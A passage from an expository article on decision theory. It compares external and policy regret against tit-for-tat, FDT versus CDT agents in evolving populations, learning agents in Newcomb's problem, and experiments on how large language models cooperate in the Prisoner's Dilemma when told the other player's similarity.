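| Program equilibrium | Whatever his program specifies | His program reads hers | Several, including Top–Left and Bottom–Right |

### Regret in repeated games

The same choice arises when someone evaluates a strategy after many rounds. Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, how much more it could have earned by repeating the best single move in every round. They calculate *external regret* by holding the opponent's actual moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret*, which instead uses the moves the opponent would have made in response to the repeated move.

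Let uₜ be the payoff in round t, which may depend on all the player's moves so far, a₁ to aₜ. For a fixed alternative move y, the two measures are:

- External regret: the largest value, over all y, of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- Policy regret: the largest value, over all y, of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Suppose someone plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. If she always cooperates, so does tit-for-tat, and she earns 200. With tit-for-tat's 100 moves held fixed, defecting every round would have earned her 300. But if she had defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated only in the first round, and she would have earned 3 + 99 × 1 = 102.

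| Strategy | Earnings | Best fixed move on the record | External regret | Best fixed move in reality | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | Defect (300) | 100 | Cooperate (200) | 0 |
| Always defect | 102 | Defect (102) | 0 | Cooperate (200) | 98 |

The player who earns 102 has done perfectly by the measure of external regret, and the one who earns 200 has done badly. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The constant defector does this by provoking tit-for-tat into defecting. Against those defections, cooperating would have earned her only 2.

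This is not an objection to Gandalf's principle. Tit-for-tat's later moves are effects of the player's earlier ones, so the state is the opponent's strategy, not its recorded moves. Given that strategy, constant cooperation scores 98 more than constant defection. A causal theorist would cooperate until round 100 and then defect, for a total of 201, because tit-for-tat would have no later round in which to retaliate.

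Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent with unlimited memory could punish one particular first move forever, and a player who doesn't know which move that is may make it. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the player can repeat each move for a batch of rounds and learn from the average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation average 1.8 or 2, depending on the player's move just before the batch, while ten rounds of defection average 1 or 1.2. The player can therefore learn from batches, but not from single rounds, that cooperation yields a higher average payoff.

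It can also be impossible to reduce external and policy regret together. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment where, if a player's last two moves were the same, she earns 1/2 for repeating that move and 1 for switching. If her last two moves differed, she earns nothing whatever she does. A player who never switches earns 1/2 a round, the most she can earn in the long run, but given her actual history, the other move would have earned 1 in every round. However, policy regret stays low when both players use algorithms that keep external regret low and react only gradually to recent moves. This result does not cover constant cooperation against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat changes its move completely after a single defection.

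### Learning and evolving agents

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* has agents that follow FDT, CDT and EDT compete directly, and argues that FDT does well in classical games as well as in Newcomb's problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its success should depend on whether FDT agents can recognise each other. Suppose a share s of the population follows FDT, the rest follow CDT, and they meet at random. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. FDT agents that can recognise each other cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They average 1 + s while CDT agents average 1, so FDT spreads.

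If agents can't tell each other apart, each FDT agent has to make the same move against everyone. She earns 2s by cooperating and 1 by defecting, where s is the FDT share of the population, so she cooperates when s is above 1/2. But CDT agents then earn 1 + 2s, which is 1 more than she does. If the more successful type spreads, FDT's share falls until FDT agents start defecting too. A population of only FDT agents does better than a population of only CDT agents, but in any such mixed population, CDT agents never do worse than FDT agents.

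Many learning agents drift towards two-boxing for a similar reason. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a small Newcomb's problem in which the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. Suppose the predictor reads the probability p that an agent will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. At any given p, one-boxing pays $10p on average and two-boxing pays $1 more. An agent that estimates the average payoff of each act and shifts towards the better one will end up always two-boxing and earning $1, although it would earn $10 by always one-boxing. The paper cites a 2021 proof by James Bell and colleagues that learners of this general kind can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may not settle at all.

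Aryal and colleagues' own agent ranks whole policies instead. It is *infra-Bayesian*: when it can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, it judges each policy by its worst expected payoff across them. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, it took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and two boxes when the predictor was less accurate. These are the best policies, and EDT switches at the same threshold. But the researchers had given the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent can earn more by ranking policies, but both sides in the philosophical dispute already accept this.

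Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe in theory how an agent might learn to cooperate with a copy of itself. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can discover that similar agents behave alike. The agents treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, as EDT does, and cooperate with an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about itself and its surroundings, its behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which its policy is the best one given its beliefs, including those about how similar other agents are to it. They argue that this kind of reasoning is rational. A causal theorist can accept that such agents predict each other better and still deny that a good prediction is a reason to cooperate.

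Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine large language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points, and said that the other player's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model answered ten times at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and less often at higher levels.

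In their written reasoning, some models treated the percentage as the chance that the other player would make the same move. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, in which case cooperating is better above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%.

Kundu and colleagues also ran what was in effect a constant-shift test, adding 3 or 7 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated. Defecting still earns 1 point more whatever the other player does, so Gandalf's principle implies that the extra points shouldn't matter. But for an agent who assumes that a dissimilar player will defect, adding 3 points lowers the similarity needed to justify cooperating from 50% to 20%. GPT-5.4 mini continued to defect, as the principle requires. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 started cooperating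 almost every time at similarity levels between 10% and 30%.

The models were much worse at judging whether the similarity was relevant. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely disregarded it. At 100% similarity, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of its answers and Gemma in about 67%. EDT gives no more support than CDT for cooperating here, because matching coin tosses are no evidence about what the other player will do.

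*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of a language model can benefit from knowing that they are playing a copy in games that reward making the same move, but that this knowledge becomes a liability in games that reward making different moves. Suppose two copies must each choose one of two doors, and each earns 1 only if they choose different doors. If they reason identically and settle on a particular door, they both earn nothing. Without some way to tell themselves apart, they can do no better than each tossing a coin, which earns each of them 1/2 on average.
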